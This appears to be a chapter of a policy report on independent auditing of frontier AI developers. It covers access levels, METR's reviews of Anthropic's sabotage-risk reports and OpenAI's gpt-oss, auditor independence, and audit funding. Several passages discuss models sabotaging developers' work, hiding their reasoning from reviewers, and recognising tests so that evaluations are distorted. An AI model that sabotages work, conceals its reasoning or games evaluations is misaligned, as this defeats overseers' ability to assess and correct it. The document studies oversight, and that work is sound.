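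Shallow access leads evaluators to miss dangers. Suppose a model assigns a 2% probability to the correct answer to a dangerous multiple-choice question. A black-box evaluator who asks 20 times has a 67% chance of never seeing that answer, while a grey-box evaluator can read the 2% directly. The problem is worse for evaluators who get no access before release, because they can test only the commercial product. Its filters may block a question that the underlying model could answer, and evaluators may mistake the refusal for a lack of knowledge. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting evaluators query a version without refusals and read the chain of thought, which can show whether a model lacked the answer or withheld it.

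A short test can cause false alarms. Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if it gets at least half of a set of biology questions right, and a particular model would get 45% right in the long run. On a test of 40 questions, that model has nearly a one in three chance of reaching half by luck. With 400 questions, the chance is about one in 40. But writing and checking 400 questions takes longer, and evaluators often have only days. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

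Some risks are hard to judge from the model alone. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it decided not to cover the general risk of a model sabotaging its own developer's work, partly because a convincing assessment might need much deeper engagement with the company. Access to documents may not be enough either. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, says that an auditor with a million documents accomplishes no more than one with none. In his view, auditors mainly need access to people.

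Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three access levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, and might suit a minor update. AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and might suit a significant jump in ability. AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, and might suit a model whose release depends on the results. They wrote the scale partly to explain the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means. ALs describe only what the evaluator receives, and are easily confused with AALs, which also cover what the auditor does with it.

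### How auditors can see secrets without leaking them

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Someone who can see a model's word probabilities can work out details of its size and design, and an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. An evaluator given a version of the model that never refuses requests could misuse it or leak ways to get past the filters.

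Other industries also have to share secrets safely. A company that wants to buy a competitor needs to see its prices and contracts, but the buyer's sales staff shouldn't see them in case the deal falls through. The buyer therefore appoints a "clean team" that works in a separate "clean room" and stays out of decisions where the information would create a conflict. AI auditors who read sensitive documents at the developer's offices could likewise work under escort, with accounts that expire when the work ends. To let auditors examine the model itself, the developer can provide an interface that runs certain grey-box and white-box analyses without handing over the weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone would need to copy the model.

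Auditors also have secrets to protect, such as their test questions. A *secure enclave*, a sealed-off computing environment, can run the auditor's test on the developer's model without revealing the test to the developer or the model to the auditor. OpenMined, which builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but Brundage and colleagues note that the trials covered only small systems that weren't in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves require everyone involved to be online at once and that such tools need to become more efficient for large computations. Auditors of the largest models will probably continue to depend on supervised access and contracts for a while.

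### Abstraction errors

Even an auditor with good access can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct finding. Brundage and colleagues use the term *abstraction error* for treating a finding about one part of a system or company as if it applied to the whole, and they describe four ways this can happen.

An auditor may examine the wrong model. A developer usually has many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The public version of a model may be well controlled while an internal version can edit the company's code without supervision.

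The tested version may differ from the deployed one even if the underlying model is the same. Suppose the auditor tests Model X without web access, and the developer then gives it a browser or loosens a filter after customers complain. The audit report would still name the correct model, but its findings would be about a version that nobody uses.

A system can be unsafe even if each of its parts passes a safety test. For example, a bank might use one AI agent that can read private files but can't send anything outside, and another that can send emails but can't open the files. Each passes its own test, but if the bank later lets the two exchange messages, the first can pass customers' data to the second, which can email it out. Testing parts separately can also overstate risk, since a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk inside a system with strong controls.

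Finally, a secure product doesn't guarantee that the model's weights are secure. The developer of Model X may check every customer's identity and monitor every request, yet keep the weights on a poorly protected server. A thief who copied them could run the model without filters. At least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. When an audit covers less, the report should list the assumptions a reader would have to make to extend its findings to the rest of the company.

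### METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report

In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models might sabotage work or take other harmful actions on their own initiative. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of such actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was very low, though not fully negligible. Anthropic released it with an internal review and an outside one, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Three months later, Brundage and colleagues wrote that some very recent assessments had reached AAL-1. METR's review gives an unusually full account of how assessors work at about that level.

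The review took about ten weeks. METR received the unredacted report, the draft internal review, sample data from Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. It then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions on which its assessment would depend, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability and that METR was seeing the model's raw reasoning and not a summary.

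This checklist turned up an error. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model trained to produce acceptable-looking reasoning may stop writing down the reasoning that reviewers need to see. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reviewer who had only tested the model would probably have missed the error.

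METR also tried to check the company's answers independently. It got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen those answers, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's. One interview is weak evidence, and METR couldn't check other claims, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, after adjusting for better algorithms, had gone into newer models.

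Anthropic gave METR both the full report and the redacted one, so METR could compare them and publicly assess what the redactions covered, whether the stated reasons for them were sound, whether they balanced Anthropic's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. The redactions were small and mostly concerned training methods. METR found them reasonable on balance and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also added a summary of some redacted evidence about how its models differed in ability.

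METR agreed that the risk was low. It agreed with Anthropic's assessment of all nine routes to sabotage in the report, and with the claim that Opus 4 was unreliable on highly complex tasks. It only "mostly" agreed with two other general claims. One was that the model couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, which METR thought was too vague about which tasks counted as complex. The other was that the model was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals, but METR thought Anthropic was overconfident that its tests had not been distorted by the model recognising them as tests.

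An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones. Some of these were new, but Anthropic had fixed many of the old ones. The process improved the report, though readers of the published version couldn't see all the mistakes in earlier drafts. Anthropic also checked METR's text for confidential information before publication and made no changes.

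### Later reviews

METR addressed the problem of invisible corrections in its next sabotage review, which examined a report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the version METR first received, and a separate document covers the revised report. The second version of the review no longer lists two significant issues and six minor ones, and readers can look up which issues were dropped.

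METR again agreed, with more reservations, that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of what the model could do on its own was a survey of 16 employees, which METR didn't think would reliably catch a worrying new ability. METR would also have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence an auditor can't have when deciding before a release.

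Access to Anthropic's staff changed some of METR's judgements. METR asked more than two dozen questions, and in one reply Anthropic disclosed that a published experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

In May 2026 METR agreed with another Anthropic report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development, but it found the report's evidence inadequate (METR, 2026). Anthropic had, for example, counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. Reporting only that METR agreed would therefore be misleading. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report, but later evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model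 couldn't automate research and development in key fields.

The reviews since then have varied considerably in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their October review as relatively lightweight because they worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Two weeks later METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers another section of the same report. Anthropic had supplied extensive private data for this review. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

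METR's publication rights also improved over the year. In the Opus 4.6 review and the October one, Anthropic could veto publication, though it never did. METR had said in March that it wanted to limit the company's control to redactions. Under the terms METR reported in November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

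Anthropic used that right heavily. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up their work. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR knew far more than it had a year earlier, but outsiders had less chance to check its reasoning. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

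### The outside review of gpt-oss

OpenAI used outsiders differently before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Anyone can download this model and train it further, so the company wanted to know whether an attacker could make it dangerous. OpenAI itself fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyber-attacks, and concluded that it still fell short of "High" capability, a threshold in the company's safety framework.

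Outside experts reviewed the method but did not repeat the experiment. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and skill for such training. That is probably true, but it means the most important result depends on the developer's own work.

METR (2025), one of the reviewers, could recommend only additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, and its recommendations had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible within 14 business days. The material it first received included transcripts from o4-mini, a different model that OpenAI had fine-tuned in the same way. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

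The review was useful within those limits. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. One was to check ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. The test mattered because an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests. An early version of ProtocolQA turned out to overestimate performance, which could have caused a false alarm. OpenAI corrected the test and reran every model.

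OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's breakdown adds up to eight, perhaps because METR counted one urgent item, a request for clear criteria for "High" capability, as only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them. Accountants couldn't give readers assurance on that basis, because the IAASB requires that readers be able to see the criteria.

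OpenAI's contracts also require outside assessors to get its written approval before publishing. This step did not change METR's conclusions, but METR had to delete a reference to differences between a confidential draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version. Readers therefore did not see part of the evidence about how OpenAI had responded to the request for clear criteria.

In the Anthropic reviews, METR judged whether the company's conclusion about risk was right. For gpt-oss, it helped improve OpenAI's method and reported which suggestions OpenAI had followed, so its work there does not confirm that the model is safe to release.

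### False precision

A label such as "AAL-2" can suggest more precision than auditors have. Nobody knows how often an AAL-1 audit misses a danger that an AAL-2 audit would catch, so the levels rank audits without showing how much more a higher-level audit catches. Krywko points out that there is still no standard for what a rigorous audit involves.

The boundaries between levels are also unclear. Brundage and colleagues include a model's logits, the raw scores behind its word probabilities, in the "black-box" access for AAL-1, but Charnock and colleagues count even the probabilities as grey-box access. Real audits can also fall between levels. In its first review of Anthropic, METR had the unredacted safety argument that Brundage and colleagues expect at AAL-2, but took many of the company's answers on trust. If developers start to advertise their levels, they will have a reason to claim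 the higher one in such cases.

Without assurance levels, readers have only the word "audited", which is less precise than a level. Like AI auditors, accountants ordinarily can't quantify their confidence, but a lender who reads "limited assurance" still knows not to expect too much. Similarly, a reader who sees that an audit was AAL-1 knows that the auditors relied heavily on what the company told them. Brundage and colleagues also list what auditors at each level can't detect, and printing this list beside the label would make a report harder to misread.

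Auditors could reduce the problem further by reporting model access, information and time separately, and by claiming an overall level only when the work meets all its requirements. METR's first review of Anthropic would then count as AAL-1 at most, despite the ten weeks and the unredacted report. The gpt-oss review would get no level, because METR reached no conclusion about how dangerous the model was.

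## Auditor independence: who chooses, pays and supervises the auditor

An AI Assurance Level describes how much an auditor could see. Readers also need to know whether the auditor had a reason to be lenient. Auditor independence means freedom from financial, personal and organisational ties that could bias the auditor's conclusion. Outsiders can rarely tell from a report whether such ties biased it, so independence rules mostly target the ties themselves.

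### Ties that can bend a conclusion

Fees are the most obvious way an auditor depends on the developer it audits. If the firm that audits Model X earns $2 million a year, including $600,000 from the developer, losing that client would cost it 30% of its income.

A firm might charge little for an audit because it expects to win a much larger consulting contract from the same developer. For a non-profit, access can matter as much as fees do for a firm. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. But it can't study an unreleased model unless the developer grants access, and a developer that dislikes one report can choose another evaluator next time. METR also uses a significant amount of free model access from the companies, and the cost of analysing the Hugging Face hack showed how valuable that access is.

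Auditors may also have to judge their own advice. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design controls and later examines them. METR's 17 recommendations on gpt-oss would have created a similar problem if OpenAI had then asked METR to judge the improved method.

An auditor who owns shares in the developer loses money if a bad report lowers the share price. In AI, someone who leaves a developer to become an evaluator may still own its shares. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may not want to offend it.

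Personal ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. This is true, and a strict ban on such moves would exclude these qualified evaluators. Brundage and colleagues instead propose cooling-off periods in both directions.

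Finally, a company may control what the auditor publishes. OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5 before it came out. Sato, who works at METR, said the public version left out details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said that none of this affected METR's conclusions. Sato also said that such a review was reasonable for a public document that wasn't meant as robust formal oversight, a justification that wouldn't apply to a report that was.

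The EU's Digital Services Act restricts some of these ties. Under Article 37, an auditor may not have provided the platform with non-audit services related to the matters being audited in the year before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the year after. The fee can't depend on the result, and no firm may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform still chooses and pays its auditor, so X could replace FTI with BDO after FTI's negative opinions.

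### Do reputation and liability keep auditors honest?

Companies choose and pay their auditors in most of finance too. Defenders of this "auditee-pays" model argue that auditors have reputations to protect and that investors can sue them. *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981), by the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo, argues that a large audit firm has more to lose by covering up for one client, because its other clients may leave if anyone finds out.

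Suppose an audit firm earns the same profit from each of 50 clients, and one of them demands a clean report it doesn't deserve. If the firm refuses, it loses one-fiftieth of its profits. If it agrees, it keeps all of them unless someone discovers the cover-up, in which case it loses everything. Refusing is more profitable if the chance of discovery is above 2%. For a firm with only six clients, the chance would have to be above about 17%. There are few frontier developers, so an auditor that specialises in them will have few clients.

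The argument also assumes that clients leave an auditor that has been too lenient, but the clients are the audited companies, and some may want leniency.

Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000 it earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company. The total was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so on DeAngelo's argument Andersen should have found it easy to refuse Enron a favour. But Enron was a very important client for the Houston office and the partners who ran the account. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to drop Enron because of its risky accounting. According to an internal email about the meeting, fees could reach $100 million a year. The partners decided to keep the client.

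Andersen had most of the other ties to Enron as well. The Powers report (2002), an investigation for Enron's board, found that Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on some of the partnerships at the centre of the scandal. Andersen then had to audit the accounting for those partnerships. Enron's chief accounting officer had come from Andersen. When Carl Bass, a technical expert at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took him off Enron matters.

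Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Andersen, lost clients and within a year had stopped auditing public companies in the US. Chaney and Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, found that the share prices of Andersen's other clients fell after it admitted destroying Enron documents, which suggests that investors care about an auditor's reputation. But the risk of ruining the firm hadn't deterred its partners in Houston. They may have thought discovery unlikely, or cared more about keeping Enron's business than about the firm as a whole.

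The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020, after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist. EY had given it clean opinions for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that for more than three years EY had not asked a bank in Singapore to confirm how much Wirecard held there, and relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. Nobody has shown that EY did this to keep the client happy. It may have been careless, which greater independence from Wirecard wouldn't have prevented.

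Liability was a weak deterrent in this case. German law at the time capped an auditor's liability for negligence at €4 million per audit of a listed company. In 2023 Germany's audit supervisor fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest. EY lost some large German clients but stayed in business.

These cases suggest that how well reputation keeps auditors careful depends on how likely their failures are to be discovered. A company that reports cash it doesn't have eventually runs out of money, but a developer's weak safeguards might go unnoticed for years, so an auditor who overlooked them would risk less damage to its reputation. The cases don't prove that reputation is useless, because the public doesn't hear about audits where a partner refused to sign.

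### The Gujarat experiment

Enron and Wirecard are single cases, so we can't know what would have happened with a different auditor. The best evidence on what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their auditors comes from an experiment with factories in India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

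In the state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's environmental regulator. The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants. They randomly chose about half to stay under the existing rules, and changed the system for the rest in several ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
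- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards. The researchers called these repeats back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures matched the back-checks.

The researchers also took independent measurements at plants under the old rules to compare the auditors' reports with actual pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, far more than in the independent measurements.

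Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the old system's problem was probably not a lack of skill or equipment.

The plants also reduced their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants. This is the most important result for anyone who wants audits to improve safety, because more honest audits might not have reduced pollution. The plants presumably expected the regulator, which could order them to close or have their electricity cut off, to act on accurate reports.

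A companion paper, *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), examined the reputation argument. Some auditors did good work even under the old rules. They seemed to earn more, though the estimates were imprecise, and their clients received fewer costly penalties. The researchers suggest that a few plants will pay for an auditor the regulator trusts. Reputation had some value in Gujarat, but it supported only a small group of good auditors, and most audit reports were still unreliable.

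### What may not carry over to AI

The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed. A policymaker who copied only the central fund might get much less than the full effect.

Random assignment worked in Gujarat because there were hundreds of plants and many qualified auditors doing similar measurements. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and few evaluators could assess any of them. If one evaluator is excellent at biology and another at cyber-attacks, random assignment could send each to the wrong company. Evaluators who move between developers may also take one company's secrets to another. A supervisor could instead choose from a short list of suitable teams, so that developers don't choose their own auditors.

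Back-checks need something that two people can measure separately and compare. An engineer can measure the same chimney a few days later. Part of an AI audit can be checked in this way, because a second team can rerun a test on a saved copy of the model. If an auditor falsifies ten of 100 test results, a supervisor who reruns ten at random has a 67% chance of catching at least one. But a supervisor can't do this with a judgement such as METR's view that a risk is "very low", because a second expert who disagreed might be wrong.

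A better payment system can remove a reason for auditors to lie, but it doesn't make them better at testing. The auditors in Gujarat were hiding something fairly easy to find. An honest AI auditor may still miss a dangerous ability, because the model hides it or because nobody knows how to test for it.

Enforcement is probably the largest difference. The regulator in Gujarat had legal powers over the plants, whereas the US government's agreement with frontier developers is voluntary. More checking doesn't always help, even when the regulator has legal powers. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report another experiment in Gujarat, in which the regulator more than doubled its inspections of some plants. Average pollution didn't fall significantly, because the extra inspections found few of the extreme polluters that the regulator was willing to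 punish.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Later statements list SpaceX instead of xAI because SpaceX owns xAI. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign.

The two-page document describes four layers of oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It set no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some dates with the administration's AI task force. Stan lists these dates, and the table below matches them to the four layers.

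| Layer | What it is for | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor a model's abilities and alignment in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop it from hacking other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checking team | To check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
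| Independent external auditor or evaluator | To assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | To receive reports from everyone above and make sure the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The design resembles financial reporting at a large company, where managers run the controls, internal auditors test them, an outside firm tests them again, and a board committee hears from all of them. Suppose the developer of Model X has a filter for biology questions. Engineers run the filter, the internal team tests it, and the outside auditor tests it again and reviews the internal team's records. If both sets of tests show that the filter misses too much, the board committee should ask the chief executive when it will be fixed. This gives the auditor someone to report to besides the managers responsible for the filter.

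The deadlines allow a company to hire its auditor on 31 December and write its minimum standards in January, so the auditor might sign a contract without knowing the criteria. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as calling these minimum "internal standards". The companies also agreed in September to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They could agree on common criteria this way, but they would still be writing the criteria for their own audits.

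The accord doesn't define independence, and Desai points out that it also doesn't say how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could therefore meet the commitment by using a consultant that had just designed its controls. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also covers two different jobs, since an evaluator may only run tests and report the scores. METR, a well-known outside evaluator, said in an earlier note, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

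Mascellino's summary mentions no duty to publish the auditor's findings, and no duty for the auditor to tell the government if the board ignores a serious problem. In Gujarat, by contrast, every audit report went to the regulator.

### Who is checking Anthropic

The White House statement, as The Jerusalem Post quotes it, names no auditors. Anthropic had already named some of its evaluators. In September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added in October that the company was also working with METR and SecureBio and was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

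Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes assessing models' alignment and trying to break their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for paying them. Anthropic will itself pay Accenture, although *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company considers pooled or government funding better.

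Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's annual revenue is about $70 billion. The announcement doesn't say how much of Anthropic's billion dollars would go to Accenture in fees, but even all of it would come to $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue. Enron's share of Andersen's revenue was similarly small, so it also matters how much of Faculty's income comes from Anthropic and how the evaluation's leaders earn their bonuses.

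Accenture's other business with Anthropic also deserves scrutiny. In December 2025 they announced a partnership to help businesses adopt Claude, with about 30,000 Accenture staff due to be trained on it. A finding that Claude is unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Accenture could reduce this conflict by separating the staff who assess Claude from those who help businesses adopt it. Anthropic has a point that a firm with experience of how businesses use AI will notice things that a laboratory might miss.

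METR's arrangement with Anthropic involves no fee. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR employees have moved into Anthropic's offices with access similar to an Anthropic employee's, and that the company can't veto their conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace and can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's November assessment.

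Evaluators who share an office with the people they assess will learn more than outsiders, but they may grow to like those people. US bank regulators have had this problem with the examiners they station inside large banks. A 2009 review led by David Beim for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that the New York Fed's supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. METR could limit the risk by rotating its six employees and having colleagues who never enter the building review their conclusions.

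### Supporters and critics of the accord

The administration presents the accord as an alternative to regulation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pointed to the accord's multiple layers of auditing and stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended. A voluntary agreement is also faster, since Congress would probably not have required an auditor at six companies within three months.

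In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours limited government. According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Wheeler (2026), a former head of the US Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach, probably the most ambitious of the six, will produce meaningful oversight. Shortly before the accord, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, similarly complained to Curi that companies' voluntary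 transparency was "only based on their goodwill".

Several critics who want stricter rules for auditors, including Desai of Schellman, sell audits themselves. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary apparently from the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly because careless competitors can undercut those who do the work properly. Contributors to Brundage and colleagues' proposal include people from METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, which could all gain work or influence if audits became routine.

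Their interest doesn't make them wrong. Auditors know better than most people how a client can narrow an audit's scope, and the undercutting that the commentary describes is much like what happened in Gujarat. But readers should be more sceptical when a proposed rule would exclude the proposer's competitors. A requirement to disclose audit fees is easy for an incumbent to meet and helps readers. Requiring an accreditation that Schellman already has might help readers too, but it would also help Schellman.

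### Who supervises the auditors?

Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include METR and the non-profit research lab Transluce, has published a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. Such a standard helps an evaluator negotiate. If a developer offers only a few days of access and demands a veto over the report, the evaluator can say that no other member would accept those terms either. This works only if the developer can't find a capable evaluator outside the group. A standard for working conditions also can't show whether the evaluator did the work well.

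Accreditation goes further, because an outside body checks the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors by tier and specialty, so a firm might qualify to check a developer's records but not to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. ISO/IEC 42001 certification already works somewhat like this, since accreditation bodies check the certifiers. An accredited auditor may still depend on one client for most of its income.

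The most ambitious proposal is a supervisor modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Large American accounting firms used to review each other, and Deloitte passed Andersen's quality controls around the time Enron collapsed. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 to replace this system for auditors of public companies. The PCAOB registers audit firms, writes standards, inspects a sample of each firm's work (every year for the largest firms) and can fine or ban offenders. A levy on public companies provides most of its funds, and the SEC appoints the board and approves its rules.

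Lamoreaux (2016) found evidence that this kind of supervision works in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* Some countries didn't let the PCAOB inspect local auditors of companies that sell shares in the US. Auditors it could inspect reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls, and gave more warnings that a client might fail, than those it couldn't. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, and countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways. Inspection also hasn't made audits reliably good. In 39% of the audits it reviewed in 2024, the PCAOB found that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion, though the accounts were not necessarily wrong.

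Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards. For Model X, the non-profit's inspectors might ask for the audit firm's files to check whether it re-marked 60 of the trial's answers, and re-mark some themselves. The inspectors would need access to the developer's secrets and would have to come from the same small group of experts as the auditors. The supervisor would also need political support. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC, though the provision didn't become law. A White House official told Curi that the frontier companies needed to agree on what they wanted, so a similar body for AI may have to wait.

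### Other ways to pay for audits

| Who pays | Existing example | Advantage | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audited company | Platform audits under the Digital Services Act | Easy to arrange, and the company bears the cost | The company can replace a strict auditor |
| A pooled fund | The Gujarat experiment | The auditor doesn't need to please the company | Someone has to run the fund and choose the auditors |
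| Government | The UK AI Security Institute | No commercial tie | Budgets and priorities change with politics |
| Donors | METR | No fee from the company | Donors have views too, and the company still controls access |
| Insurers | Early product testing by UL | The insurer loses money if the check is too lenient | The insurer's loss stops at the policy limit |

METR shows that donations can pay for serious work. METR's *Updates* reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. At $1 million or more per AAL-2 audit, that could pay for dozens of audits, although METR also does other research. But some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies, and critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into reducing risks from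 AI. An evaluator that charges no fees can therefore still struggle to persuade people that it is impartial.

Insurers have a financial incentive to want thorough inspections, which donors and governments lack, because an insurer may have to pay for damage caused by a fault its inspector overlooked. That is why American fire insurers supported UL's testing of electrical products in its early years. The incentive is weaker for the worst risks because insurers cap their coverage. If an insurer covers Model X for up to $100 million and the model contributes to a disaster that costs $50 billion, the insurer still owes only $100 million. It therefore has little financial reason to look harder for a fault that could cause such a disaster than for one that could cause $100 million in damage.

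Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Rivals have the expertise and no reason to be lenient, but they have reasons to exaggerate faults and copy good ideas. The same concerns would apply if two American developers reviewed each other's models.

A developer could keep paying for its audits while a board committee or a supervisor chooses the auditor, ideally for a fixed term of several years so that managers can't dismiss the auditor over one bad report. Brundage and colleagues also want standard contract terms that make it harder to shop around for a favourable auditor. Another inexpensive remedy is to disclose changes of auditor. When a listed American company changes its financial auditor, it must announce this within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements about the accounts. A similar rule for AI would let readers know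 whether the previous auditor of Model X left after an argument over the biology trial.

### Can staff speak freely to evaluators?

An auditor with no financial ties to a company still needs its employees to be candid. In its first review of Anthropic, for example, METR interviewed an employee as one check on the company's answers. Employees who fear for their jobs may repeat the official account.

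On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (October 2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said that an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

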